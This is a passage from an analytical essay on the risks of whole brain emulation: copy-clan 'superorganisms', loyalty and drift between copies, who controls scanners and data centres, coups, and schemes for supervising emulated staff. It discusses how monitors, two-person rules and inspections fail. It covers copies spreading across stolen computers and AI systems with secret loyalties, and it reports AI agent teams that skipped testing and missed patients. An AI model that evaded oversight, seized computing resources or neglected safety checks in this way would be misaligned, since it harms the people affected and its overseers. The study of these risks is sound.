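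Hanson is more convincing about learning. A copy that lasts a day cannot build up skills. If copies last longer and adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

Shulman's extra saved states solve part of this. One copy could spend years becoming a tax specialist, and the owner could then test it and start short-lived copies from its saved state. But a group with a thousand specialities would need a thousand saved states, each shaped by years of separate experience, and the owner would have to test every one. Such a group would be more like a thousand close relatives than one person. Resetting would do the least harm to work in jobs that change little, such as guarding a prison, and the most in research and management. Unfortunately, a tyrant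 most needs loyalty from guards and police.

Hanson also thinks contracts, trade and property rights could achieve most of Shulman's gains more easily. Farmers have long accepted a system in which they starve if they cannot get enough food from their land, without needing to share anyone's values. A copy could agree, before it existed, to start with certain resources and to die when it could no longer pay for its computer. Employers would still select people who would honour such a bargain, but would not need devoted followers. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rights within a family would take little extra effort.

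In the accountant's case, a contract could capture much of the fivefold gain, provided that somebody enforced it when a copy changed its mind. But Shulman also considers situations where no court can help, such as war and political struggles, and a contract cannot stop the people who signed it from overthrowing the court. Hanson is probably right that most businesses would not need superorganisms, but he does not show that people who wanted to seize or keep power could do as well without them.

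Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would take over the world. In a note added to the post, he accepts that copies of one intensively trained worker would find it easier to share values, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales as a result. However, a superorganism far too small to take over the world could still be dangerous if it staffed both a country's police force and the courts meant to restrain the police.

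### How long copies would stay alike

In his debate with Hughes, Hanson leaned towards thinking that copies would diverge quickly enough for society to treat them mostly as separate people, though he warned against confidence in such opinions. Hughes agreed, except that separate identities might never develop if a network connected many copies so tightly that they shared one consciousness. Such a network would be an alternative to resetting, but nobody knows how to connect human minds this way.

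Without such a network, fast copies would grow apart after very little calendar time. At a speed-up of 1,000, each copy would gain ten years of its own experience in about 3.7 days.

People can change a good deal in less time than that. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed students through six years of medical school. The correlation between their first-year and sixth-year scores averaged 0.56 across five major personality traits. If scores follow a bell curve, then when two students differed on a trait in the first year, the one with the higher score had about a 69% chance of still being higher in the sixth, compared with 50% if the trait had no stability. Errors in the questionnaires probably make people look more changeable than they are. Even so, a similar amount of change could happen in a fast emulation in just over two days.

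The students also changed in the same direction. Their average score for agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation, while conscientiousness fell by 0.25. Copies in the same job might likewise change together and become less like copies in other jobs. An owner who compared only copies doing the same work could miss a change that affected all of them.

Selectors may underestimate such changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) compared personality with more than 20 other aspects of life and asked a representative sample of 887 Americans how much they thought each changed. They concluded that people overestimate how stable personality is. A board that made the same mistake would trust an old assessment for too long.

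Twin studies suggest that shared genes and a shared home do not keep two people the same. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* quotes Loehlin and Nichols's finding that environment seems to account for at least half the variation in personality, and that the environment that matters is almost uncorrelated between twins. According to *The importance of genotype-by-age interactions for the development of repeatable behavior*, environmental effects accumulate over life and become the main source of personality differences in old age. Copies would start out much more alike than twins because they would share every memory up to the moment of copying, but after that they would have separate experiences, as twins do.

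None of these studies measured loyalty. A person might become more agreeable while staying just as loyal to an employer, or lose that loyalty after one betrayal with little change in their personality scores. The studies do show that the results of testing a saved state should not be relied on for years of subjective time. A fast emulation might therefore need retesting every day.

### Loyal to whom

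A copy could be loyal to its template, to its fellow copies, or to an outside principal, meaning the employer, court or public it is supposed to serve. If a government emulated a trusted general, a copy loyal to the template would do what the general would have wanted, even if voters had since chosen a different policy. A copy loyal to its fellow copies would cover up their crimes, and only a copy loyal to the government would report them.

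Copies with identical values may not be loyal to one another. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that if all the emulations believed the individual was paramount, or if all of them were psychopaths, they would gain little from having that in common. Each might want the same computer for itself. Shulman argues that a selfish emulation would still have a reason to make its copies less selfish. If it planned to become two copies and cared equally about both, it would want them to care about each other, and it could use training to make them do so.

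Identical twins offer some evidence about how copies would treat each other. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of betrayal game that students played in the Swiss power experiment. The identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently, perhaps partly because they felt closer, which the researchers also examined. Two newly made copies would be much more alike than any twins, but they would not have spent years together.

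Close relatives also have more to fight over. *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* (Khan, Brewer and Archer, 2020) found that participants reported more conflict and more physical aggression with full siblings than with half siblings. Khan and colleagues had expected full siblings to get on better. Copies might have even more to quarrel about, since they would all remember the same home and the same spouse.

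Copies who get on well with each other would not necessarily be kind to outsiders. *Personality and Birth Order in Monozygotic Twins Adopted Apart* (Segal 2008) describes a study in which five-year-old twins were less helpful and friendly than other children towards a child they did not know, though no more aggressive. Identical and fraternal twins behaved alike, so genetic similarity doesn't seem to explain the result. The study is weak evidence about adults, and weaker still about emulations, but it does not suggest that twins who cooperate with each other are also more cooperative with other people.

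Hanson gave a clearer example of the danger in his debate with Hughes, while arguing that wage laws would be hard to enforce. John Smith, an emulation, needs 10,000 workers. The computing for each worker costs $1 a year, but the law requires him to pay each one $100 a year. He could hire them legally for $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson presumes the copies would not complain. To catch John, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently.

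A human employer with 10,000 illegally paid workers would have much more to fear. If each worker independently had a one in a thousand chance of going to the police, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about 1 in 22,000. But if one of John's copies thought the arrangement was fair, the others probably would too, so their decisions would not be independent. The missile officers at Malmstrom showed that different people can also protect one another, but they had to build up the trust that John's copies would start with.

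John's family would score very well on a test that only measured how well copies worked together. To find out whether the copies were loyal to anyone outside the family, a tester would have to set the family's interests against an outsider's, such as by letting one copy discover that another was stealing from the public. An honest government would keep the saved state whose copies reported the theft, while an owner who planned to share in the proceeds would delete that state and keep the one whose copies said nothing.

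## Who controls the scanners and computers: Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis

John Smith can run 10,000 secret copies of himself only if he has computers to run them on. Whoever owned the computers would have power over even the most carefully chosen template. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation could be catastrophic and what governments could do to make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the underlying technologies mature and on how easily people can steal computing time.

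### Which technology arrives last

An emulation needs a scanner that can read a whole brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. Emulation becomes possible when the last of these arrives, and by then the other two may have been improving for years.

To make rough estimates, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 hypothetical histories in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, varying how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, and how long scanning and neuroscience take. Each history included a project with a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion. He then calculated how many real-time emulations $1 million would buy when the first one became possible. He thought an emulation could start to compete with human workers at a price of about $1 million.

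| Last to arrive | Share of histories | Emulations per $1 million at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | often under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Scanning | 8% | often under 1,000, sometimes billions |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulated person will be expensive, and there will be few others for some time. Governments will have had plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals. If neuroscience is the last requirement, a breakthrough could come after decades of little apparent progress, when there are already enough cheap computers to run a large workforce of emulated people.

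The least common case, in which scanning arrives last, is the most worrying for anyone choosing a template. Computers would be plentiful but scans scarce, so Sandberg expects a few brains might supply a great many emulations. If the people choosing misjudged someone's character, they would copy that mistake widely before anyone had seen how that person behaved as an emulation.

Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think it would be safer for emulation to come soon, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) also recommends doing the research as soon as possible, so that limited computing power acts as a "natural barrier". Eckersley and Sandberg add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

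Those two recommendations conflict to some extent. If projects scan thousands of people and then wait until neuroscience is advanced enough to run the scans, a single bad template will matter less, but it could become possible to run all of those people at almost the same time. The owner of the archive could also run a million copies of one person and none of the others, so a varied archive protects the public only if somebody can make the owner use that variety.

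The percentages in the table are not reliable forecasts. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses. When he used an older set of data on computer prices, computing power arrived last in only 32% of the histories that succeeded, and neuroscience in 51%. If emulation ever arrives, the main version of his model gives an even chance that it does so by 2064.

### What a data centre could run in 2026

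The computing power an emulation would need depends on how much biological detail it must include, which is still unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, estimated about 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of simple spiking neurons and about 10²² for a model that also follows the electrical activity within each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a faithful emulation might have to include individual molecules, which would require far more.

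Nvidia's B200 chip is rated at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on common AI calculations, and this estimate assumes that a chip of that speed costs $40,000. A data centre with 500,000 of them would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the scale of the largest AI sites in 2026.

| | 10¹⁸ operations a second | 10²² operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to run one person in real time | 400 | 4 million |
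| Cost of those chips | $16 million | $160 billion |
| What the data centre could run | 1,250 people | one person at an eighth of normal speed |

On the lower estimate, enough computing power is already available, since the $16 million needed to run one emulation in real time is well within the budgets Sandberg considered. Scanning or neuroscience would then be the last to be ready, and every year of delay would make the arrival of emulations more sudden. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, $1 million would buy a sixteenth of a real-time emulation today and about 2,000 emulations in thirty years. On the higher estimate, it would buy only a fifth of one after thirty years, and the change would be gradual.

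The owner of the data centre could also use it to run 12 people at 100 times normal speed. In principle the owner could run one person at 1,250 times normal speed, but the chips would have trouble exchanging signals quickly enough. If the program updated every neuron once per simulated millisecond, each update would have to finish in 0.8 microseconds. Light travels only about 240 metres in that time, less than the width of a large site.

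These figures are generous, because chips rarely reach their rated speed when they have to wait for data from one another. Even so, they suggest that large populations would be hard to hide at first. Each person would use about 800 kilowatts on the lower estimate, so John's 10,000 copies would need eight gigawatts. Until computers are nearly as cheap to run as Hanson's example assumed, an inspector could look for John's copies by checking who was buying that much electricity.

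### If computing time is easy to steal

In Hanson's emulation economy, every copy has to pay for its computer, which limits the number of copies. A copy on a stolen computer pays nothing and can spend its time breaking into other computers to make room for more copies. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time were easy to steal. A government with good hackers could seize a rival's data centres and fill them with its own copies.

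As in an epidemic, the outcome depends on whether *R* is above 1, where *R* is the average number of further copies that each stolen copy finds room for before the owner removes it. If *R* is 0.8, the theft dies out after an average of five copies, including the first. If *R* is 1.2, each round is a fifth larger than the last, and one copy becomes a million after about 76 rounds, unless the copies happen to be caught early. At one round a week, that takes a year and a half. A modest improvement in either security or hacking could therefore determine whether the theft dies out or spreads widely.

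Criminals have stolen computing time for years. The Register's *Crooks make it rain by seeding cloud with zombies* (2011) describes malware that added victims' computers to a paid network for testing financial trading software, with the payments credited to the attackers. *Botcoin* (2014) was the first large study of criminals who used hijacked computers to mine Bitcoin. Alex Snoeren, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego press release that if such mining ever became very profitable, it "could reinvigorate the malware industry". A stolen computer that could do a lawyer's or an engineer's work might be worth much more.

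But Bitcoin mining suits hijacked home computers because each machine can work alone. The parts of an emulated brain would have to exchange signals constantly, and thousands of laptops connected over the internet would do this far too slowly. Early thieves would need to break into data centres, which are fewer and better guarded.

Attackers might have help from AI. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction project's forum, one participant suggested that a highly capable AI would find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. The participant was speculating about a fictional world, but real AI has since advanced much further than emulation. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses too, so it isn't obvious which side would gain more.

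### Open research or a regulated monopoly

Eckersley and Sandberg think that sharing research openly would make emulation safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they could not. Published software would let many groups run emulations, so no single group would have a commanding lead, and outsiders could check the code for hidden changes. But it would also let people run emulations on stolen computers. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards thinking that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

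The alternative to openness is a monopoly or heavy regulation, which could keep reckless developers from outpacing cautious ones. People who favour this approach worry most about accidents, while people who favour openness tend to worry more about what a monopolist would do with so much power.

Suppose that each group able to run emulations has a 2% chance of being malicious. With only one group, there is a 2% chance that a malicious group controls everything. With 50 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one is malicious, but it would typically have only a fiftieth of the computing power, and 49 others could resist it. Having 50 groups is probably better if computers are secure. If they aren't, the malicious group can steal the others' computing power, and the chance that a malicious group controls everything rises from 2% to 64%.

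The same disagreement came up at a workshop on emulation and AI safety in March 2019. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the possibility that one emulated "bad actor" could dominate everyone else. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, asked whether a few wise people or the general public should oversee the world's AI. He pointed out that a few people already control it, and that nobody chose them for their wisdom. Goertzel preferred democratic control, but Wiley was doubtful because crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can mistreat minorities.

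A monopoly would need a regulator that could overrule it, and it must not be able to replace that regulator the way Niger's president replaced his judges. A mixed policy looks more promising. A government could require developers to publish their emulation software while it licensed the few data centres able to run it. Anyone could then inspect the software, but a thief would still need access to one of those data centres to run it.

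### Who holds the equipment now

An emulation project would depend on several kinds of equipment and data, and different people hold the nearest equivalents today.

| Point of control | Who holds the nearest equivalent | What the holder of the future version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Universities, research institutes and non-profits | Decide whom to scan |
| Stored scans | Research groups, which publish many of them | Start new copies of a template |
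| Emulation software | Research groups and small companies | Alter the minds that it runs |
| Chips | Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them | Decide who can buy them |
| Data centres | Mostly a few large technology companies | Stop copies, or change their speed |

Scanning is the least concentrated of these. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a method from E11 Bio, a non-profit organisation, that makes each neuron light up in a distinct colour so researchers can trace it with an ordinary light microscope. It also describes PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. At that rate, proofreading a human brain of 1.2 litres would take about two million years. Finishing within a year would require working two million times faster, so even scanning may end up controlled by organisations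 with a great deal of computing power.

Control of chips and data centres is much more concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could restrict the supply by pressuring a few firms. They could not easily restrict a stored scan, which anyone can copy.

The owner of a data centre would also have the most direct power over the emulations. In Gizmodo's report of one of his talks, Anders Sandberg mentions that an emulation might have no legal protection, in which case someone could edit its mind destructively. The report also discusses whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time. Without deleting a troublesome auditor, an owner could slow her to a hundredth of normal speed, so that a day's work took her more than three months. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations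 from such treatment is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. The same protection would help the public, since an auditor is of little use to them if she depends on the person she is auditing.

### Emulated staff and coups

The closest detailed analysis of how someone could turn such control into political power is about AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that anyone who seizes a government, like a president who outstays his term, has needed other people to cooperate. AI that could replace those people would remove that need. They identify three risk factors.

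One risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution instead of to its rules or the law. A president might replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only him. Emulated staff look safer in this respect because they would have human consciences and might refuse, but refusing would achieve very little if the law let the owner delete an emulation and start another copy. The owner could also have picked an obedient template, or used Shulman's methods of testing and resetting. *Uploading Brain into Computer* considers an emulation that quits because it no longer sees the value of the project, and asks whether deleting it would be ethical and whether it has to honour a contract that only its template signed.

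Secret loyalty is another risk factor. A developer could train an AI to serve him while it appears to serve its users, and it might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. An emulation could have a secret loyalty without any tampering, because a template who secretly belonged to a political faction or worked for a foreign government would bring that loyalty into every copy. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend scanning people before neuroscientists understand brains well. This would allow more people into the first population, but it would make secret loyalties particularly hard for inspectors to find.

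The last risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, such as planning strategy or attacking computer systems. This applies to emulations almost unchanged, except that few of them could be run at first. A gigawatt data centre running 1,250 emulated people could not replace a national police force, but 1,250 copies of an excellent hacker, working day and night, might be able to disable the communications of people who would otherwise resist. On the higher estimate, the same building could not run even one hacker at normal speed. AI would be far more useful to somebody planning a coup in the next few years.

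### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Governments have already shown that they can stop a company from offering a powerful system. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models. A commentary in Just Security noted that the order did not create compulsory licences, and argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without legislation.

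The government found another way within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the version open to the public. The rule was about foreigners, but the withdrawal also cut off American customers. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

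OpenAI soon gave way under pressure too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

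This is a precedent for a state acting quickly on emulation, and for acting under rules the public cannot read. A government with the same powers could stop a reckless company from selling emulated labour, or stop every company except the one whose copies were loyal to the president.

The controls also limited who could use the models, which is different from switching them off. Anthropic's models returned nineteen days after they were withdrawn. In that time, emulations that kept running inside a company at 100 times normal speed would have lived through more than five years and could have done a great deal of work for their owner.

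The government could act so quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could shut off access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, and that export controls then help only if applied at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have also left the US federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

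A leaked saved state would be just as hard to recall, and it would contain a person. The authorities would have to control the chips instead. That would be practical today on the lower estimate, because running one copy requires 400 of the best chips and the electricity bill would be very large. But if chip speeds doubled every two years, a single chip could run a copy after about 17 years, and anyone with the file could run that person at home.

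## Salamon and Shulman's proposals for supervising emulations

Whoever controls the chips decides which emulations can run, but somebody would still have to supervise the ones that do. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, colleagues at the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research group now called MIRI, suggested ways to do this without relying entirely on the template's good character. Salamon presented some of their joint work at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (MIRI, 2014).

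### Fixed roles and a four-year lead

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon described emulation as a stage that could not last, because emulated researchers could design advanced AI faster than human ones. She thought going through that stage first would probably make a good outcome more likely, partly because a project could control emulations in ways that no employer can control human staff.

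She illustrated this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison design in which unseen guards could watch any inmate at any time. She called it "sort of a dystopic vision", but it showed how a structure could make people's behaviour more predictable. An emulation project could test somebody, restart them from the same saved state, test them again, and then give copies narrow roles in a larger system. One copy might write changes to an AI, another might look for faults in them, and a third might decide whether to run the result. The testers would need to know only how each copy behaves in its own job, which is much easier to find out than how the template would behave with unlimited power.

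In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that a project could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose candidates in advance. It could also design institutions in which members did best by behaving well, and have many fast copies of the emulations monitor later, less human AI.

In the talk, Salamon also argued that emulation could make an arms race less dangerous. The United States had the atomic bomb about four years before any other country. If a project with a similar lead ran emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to prepare safeguards before a rival caught up. Computers would also seem to the emulations to improve more slowly. When chips become twice as fast, emulations can think twice as fast too, so the chips do no more calculations per subjective second than before. Emulated researchers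 would therefore have more subjective time to understand each generation of AI.

These advantages partly conflict. If the project reset a researcher every week for 4,000 years, she would start again about 208,000 times and know her earlier results only from notes. If the project let her remember them, its original tests would soon be out of date. Some work, such as building chips or running experiments on living brains, would not speed up with the researchers.

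Salamon was least certain whether emulation could come before AI, because faster chips, better brain imaging and more neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI. Because AI is now far ahead, an emulation project would need a lead over AI developers as well as over other emulation projects.

### Inspection teams from rival powers

The project with the lead may not be trustworthy, and its rivals will not want to take its word. Shulman addressed this in his 2010 paper on superorganisms. He imagined two hostile states that want to ban a dangerous technology but expect each other to cheat. Copies of a different template staff each government. The states could enforce their treaty as follows:

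1. Each government contributes copies of its own template to joint inspection teams.
2. Each team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering. Anyone can read the program's code, and all the members can check the cameras and other feeds coming into it.
3. The teams observe and test everyone in the world for violations.
4. Each member has an independent way to raise the alarm, so one side's copies cannot silence the other's.
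5. Messages from the team are public, and short enough to leave little room for codes.
6. The states regularly return the inspectors to saved states, so that they forget what they saw.

The last two steps address an old arms control problem, that an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. A general might let an inspector into a missile base if the inspector could report only "violation" or "no violation" and would remember nothing the next day.

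Forgetting would be a weakness in an inspector, as it would in a guard. If a laboratory bought slightly more equipment each week, she might not notice the increase. She would need records of her earlier visits, but more detailed records would also be more useful to a spy.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) discuss a related idea, "treaty bots", which are artificial minds built to enforce an agreement. Two rivals could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest having the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, though this fails if the less skilled side cannot build one that is good enough. Shulman's mixed teams partly avoid the problem because each state supplies inspectors it already trusts, but both states would still depend on the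 shared program that runs the inspectors.

The teams would protect the two governments from each other, but would not protect citizens from either government. Inspectors who could watch and test everyone to find illegal weapons could also search for dissidents, if both governments wanted that.

### Five hundred years in office

A six-month term limit, like the one textbooks give for Roman dictators, would be of little use for an emulated official running 1,000 times faster than a human. If the law counted calendar months, the official would have 500 subjective years in office. If it counted subjective months, the term would last about four and a half hours, and humans would have to fill the post 2,000 times a year. A human board that met monthly would let more than 80 subjective years pass between meetings.

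One remedy is to pause the emulations while humans check their work. A paused emulation would not experience the wait, even if the review took a month. With Salamon's four-year lead, a project could pause its emulations for nine months of every year, and they would still have 1,000 subjective years before the rival caught up. A project without a lead would be much more reluctant to pause, and no project could do it after losing control of its computers.

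Speed would also give emulations more chances to turn against humans in any calendar year. Hanson hopes they would leave human property alone, much as workers today don't rob the retired, because doing so would threaten laws and markets that they depended on too. In his review on Econlib, Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance per calendar year would be around 40%. That is correct if about 100 generations pass in the year:

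1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If a generation lasts 25 years, this requires a speed-up of 2,500. At Hanson's typical speed-up of 1,000, only 40 generations would pass, and the chance would be about 18%.

The calculation also assumes that each generation's decision is independent of the last. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5% chance that the emulations' values and institutions will lead them to seize human property, and that otherwise no generation ever tries. The first generation is then as dangerous as in Caplan's example, but the risk for the whole year is also just 0.5%. Real generations would probably fall between these extremes. Copies restarted from the same saved state would resemble their predecessors far more than children resemble their parents, which would bring the year's risk closer to 0.5%, while drift among long-running copies would raise it. The risk per generation could also rise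 as emulations came to run more of the economy and depended less on humans.

Bostrom and Shulman apply similar reasoning to wars and revolutions. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans and had a revolution once every century of their own time, a human who lived beside them for 80 years would have to survive 800 revolutions. The two conclude that humans would need extraordinarily stable institutions, but recognise that the same methods could make a tyranny just as stable.

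### Overseers who think alike

Humans could not read everything such fast emulations wrote, so other emulations or AI would have to do much of the supervising. Overseers made from the same template as the workers would share the workers' blind spots.

Rules for handling nuclear weapons require a second person to guard against mistakes and unauthorised acts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people who can detect an incorrect or unauthorised step to be present during any operation with a weapon, apart from specific exceptions. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) treats it as a violation if one person alone has an opportunity to tamper, even if they don't. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. In missile silos, according to President and the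 Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

Two copies of one person could stand at the two keys and turn them together. Suppose that each member of a pair has a probability *p* of being willing to misuse a weapon, and that *r* is the correlation between them. The chance that both are willing is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is one in a thousand and the two people are independent, the chance is one in a million. If they are identical, it is one in a thousand, so the second person adds nothing. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than for independent people. Using two templates would therefore help a great deal, but if the same board chose both for the same qualities, it would help much less than simple multiplication suggests.

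Another nuclear rule would be harder to apply to copies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers secrets about how to get round a weapon's safeguards. If one copy learned such secrets, every copy later made from it would know them, so a project would need to keep separate saved states for the people who design its safeguards and the people who guard them. Bostrom and Shulman add that an attacker with an exact copy could experiment on it until some trick worked, then use it on the whole copy family.

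Overseers can also fail because each leaves the problem to somebody else. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, an AI manager and eight AI programmers, all running on the same model, had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager divided the work among the programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

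When agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked in teams, their programs caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than when the model worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two least capable ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they discovered that it would miss patients. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but for much less of the gap in a second experiment, on recommending news articles.

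A single agent running on the same model did better, so the teams' failure cannot have come from a blind spot in the model. The agents had divided up the work, and none took responsibility for the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams that mixed models, so their results don't show whether mixing them would help. They borrowed the idea of diffused responsibility from research on human bystanders, and emulated people would presumably have the same weakness.

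Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down what safety required and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. Giving an emulation a similar role would give one copy a great deal of unchecked power, which the two-person rule is meant to prevent. A project could instead let the safety officer halt work without approval, but require someone from a different template to approve any changes.

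### When the staff side with the leader

Overseers who notice a problem must also be able to act on it. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. It removed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

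He became a director again in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a public mission as well as profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. These powers are substantial on paper, but so was the power to dismiss the chief executive, which failed in practice.

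The OpenAI case shows that a refusal to cooperate, which stopped some presidents from outstaying their terms, can also protect a leader. The staff refused to work without Altman, and many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares that the crisis threatened. The case does not show whether the board was right about him.

A copy family could make the same threat with even fewer dissenters. Its supervisors could respond by running copies of somebody else, but only if they controlled the computers, had another trained template ready, and knew whatever the first family had never written down. A project that wanted to remain able to dismiss the first family would have to employ a second one from the start and practise handing work over to it.

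### Votes, courts and punishment for copies

The public could not rely on elections to remove a bad leader who could create voters. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss this problem of "voting-clones" and suggest that people might have to share their own vote with their copies. A mayor who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would no longer help anyone win an election.

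This rule could leave emulations almost powerless. In Hanson's scenario, a trillion emulations might descend from a thousand templates, so they would share a thousand votes against those of about eight billion humans. If each copy had a full vote, humans would make up less than 1% of the electorate. A compromise could give copies full votes once they had lived apart long enough to become different people. But the waiting period would have to be measured in calendar time, or fast copies could complete it within days.

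Governments could instead limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to being able to make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They think almost any society would restrict reproduction if people could do that, perhaps by requiring a deposit to cover each child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. They add that the law might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power, even though the copies would matter morally as much as anyone else, so that whoever made them would not benefit from the crime.

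Courts would have to decide which copies were responsible for an offence. The blog Conscious Entities (2015) describes a hypothetical robot criminal whose program moves to a new body and confesses. It seems natural to punish the program and not the old body, but anyone could then make many copies of the program, and it is much less clear that they would all deserve punishment for what one robot did. The time of copying seems important, because a copy made after a theft would remember stealing, while one made the day before would have done nothing, although it might well have done the same in the thief's place.

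Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two recent copies of a mind may be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 60. They suggest that related copies could share some rights and responsibilities.

Punishing individuals would not deter members of a superorganism, who already accept deletion. Bostrom and Shulman think penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. A court could, for example, fine the whole copy family or forbid new copies from the saved state. Shared penalties would give the family a reason to prevent crimes but also to hide them, and would punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

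These laws would work only if the authorities could find out what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector, itself a digital mind, that could look at everything, report any crime and then delete its memories of the visit. A court would have to trust the report, because the inspector, the only witness, would no longer remember what it saw.

### Whether supervision would violate rights

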